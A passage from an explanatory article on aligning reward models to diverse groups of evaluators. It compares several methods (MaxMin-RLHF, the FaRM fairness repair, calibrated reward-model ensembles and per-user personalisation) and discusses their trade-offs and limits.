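| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
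| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics it did slightly worse than MaxMin-RLHF once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the minority then had enough labels of its own and the shared features became a hindrance. The researchers used synthetic preferences that overlapped by design. The majority wanted short reviews, and brevity also made up 30% of what the minority wanted. Real groups may have less in common. If a group gives no labels, the data can't determine its weights.

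Mukherjee and colleagues also calculate how much extra data the max-min rule requires because the developer has to identify the worst-off group. In their bound, the extra data grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap between that group and the next on a measure related to the groups' rewards. If the gap is half as large, identifying the worst-off group can take 16 times as many labels.

### Repairing a finished reward model

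Li and colleagues, whose audit found unequal accuracy across groups, also tried to repair reward models without recruiting anyone. Their method, FaRM, pairs answers that GPT-4o wrote as members of different groups, then retrains the reward model with a penalty for scoring the two answers differently. A second penalty keeps the model's parameters close to their original values, since without it the easiest solution would be to give every answer the same score.

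The average gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups in PRISM fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for a reward model based on Gemma, and from 5.5 to 3.1 for one based on Llama. However, the Llama model's accuracy on a general benchmark also fell, from 84.9% to 73.9% on difficult chat questions and from 94.5% to 86.1% on reasoning.

This trade-off makes the smaller gaps hard to interpret, because a reward model that scored answers at random would agree with every group half the time and show no gap. Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for groups the model had previously served badly and fell slightly for some others, so the correction did more than add noise. But they chose the best settings using the test data, which probably makes the results look better than they would on new data.

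The method may also address the wrong problem. It makes the model score GPT-4o's imitations of, say, a Buddhist and a non-religious person equally, which doesn't teach it which answers Buddhists prefer. It could help if a reward model penalises a group's style of expression for no good reason, but it can't supply preferences missing from the labels.

### Several reward models instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models and weights them so that together they reproduce the disagreement among evaluators. If 60% of evaluators prefer the essay answer, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score it higher. The developer can then train a separate language model on each reward, whereas the corrections described so far all produce one language model for everyone.

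The method doesn't require information about who gave each label or which group that person belongs to. It fits the first reward model to the share of votes each answer received and each later one to the errors that remain, adjusting the weights each time. The researchers prove that the number of reward models needed depends on the error a developer will accept, not on the size of the population.

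They tested the method on four datasets, including MultiPref. Ensembles of two to four reward models matched the votes better than any single model could, and the improvement levelled off at around six. But this comparison assigns all of a single model's votes to the answer it scores higher, although an ordinary reward model can also represent a 60–40 split through a score gap of 0.41. The result therefore doesn't show that the ensemble predicts disagreement better than ordinary training on individual labels would.

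The developer also has to decide how to use the models. It could show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random in proportion to the weights. Random choice keeps the minority's answer from disappearing, but fewer people may get the answer they want. If 60% of applicants want the essay answer, 52% get the answer they want when the chatbot gives the essay answer 60% of the time, compared with 60% when it always does.

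This correction changes only the rule, so if low-income students make up 20% of the pool instead of 40%, the ensemble will reproduce the wrong split. The ensemble can also miss very small groups, because its error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares. Leaving out a group that makes up 2% of evaluators, such as the wheelchair users in the earlier example, adds at most 0.0004 to the error on any pair.

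The method works best with several evaluators per pair. If 60% of the population prefers one answer and four randomly chosen people judge the pair, the share of them who prefer that answer will have an average squared error of 0.06 from chance alone. With enough pairs, training can still find the best ensemble, but the developer can't easily check how closely it matches the population.

### A reward for each user

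Personalisation goes further by learning what each user wants. A chatbot that has data on a student's family income, or on which answers the student likes, can give one applicant the grant answer and another the essay answer. Neither group has to lose out, and their shares of the pool matter much less. In Elle's audit, using the prompt to tell a reward model whom to represent had little effect, so personalisation has to rely mostly on training or on feedback from users.

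When a reward model is personalised to one user, that user is the whole pool of evaluators, and most users give very little feedback. Twenty choices are as unreliable a guide to a user's taste as 20 random evaluators are to a population's. Developers can supplement a user's feedback with patterns learned from other people, but this will help least for users who differ from everyone in the original pool. Halpern and colleagues point out that practical methods sometimes need strong assumptions about how preferences vary. They also warn that extreme personalisation could create echo chambers, which is one reason they prefer a small number of reward models.

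Personalisation doesn't remove the need for defaults, because new users have no history and many people never change a setting. OpenAI offers personalisation but calls a model's defaults "powerful", and wants the public to help choose both the defaults and the limits on personalisation. Those decisions apply to everyone, so the developer still needs a pool that represents the target population and a rule for combining its judgements.

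Personalisation also doesn't help when an answer affects someone other than the user. The landlord's chatbot can learn what the landlord wants in a letter, but the tenant has no profile in the system, and one letter has to serve them both. A hospital that publishes one page of advice for all its patients also has to choose a single version for people who want different things.
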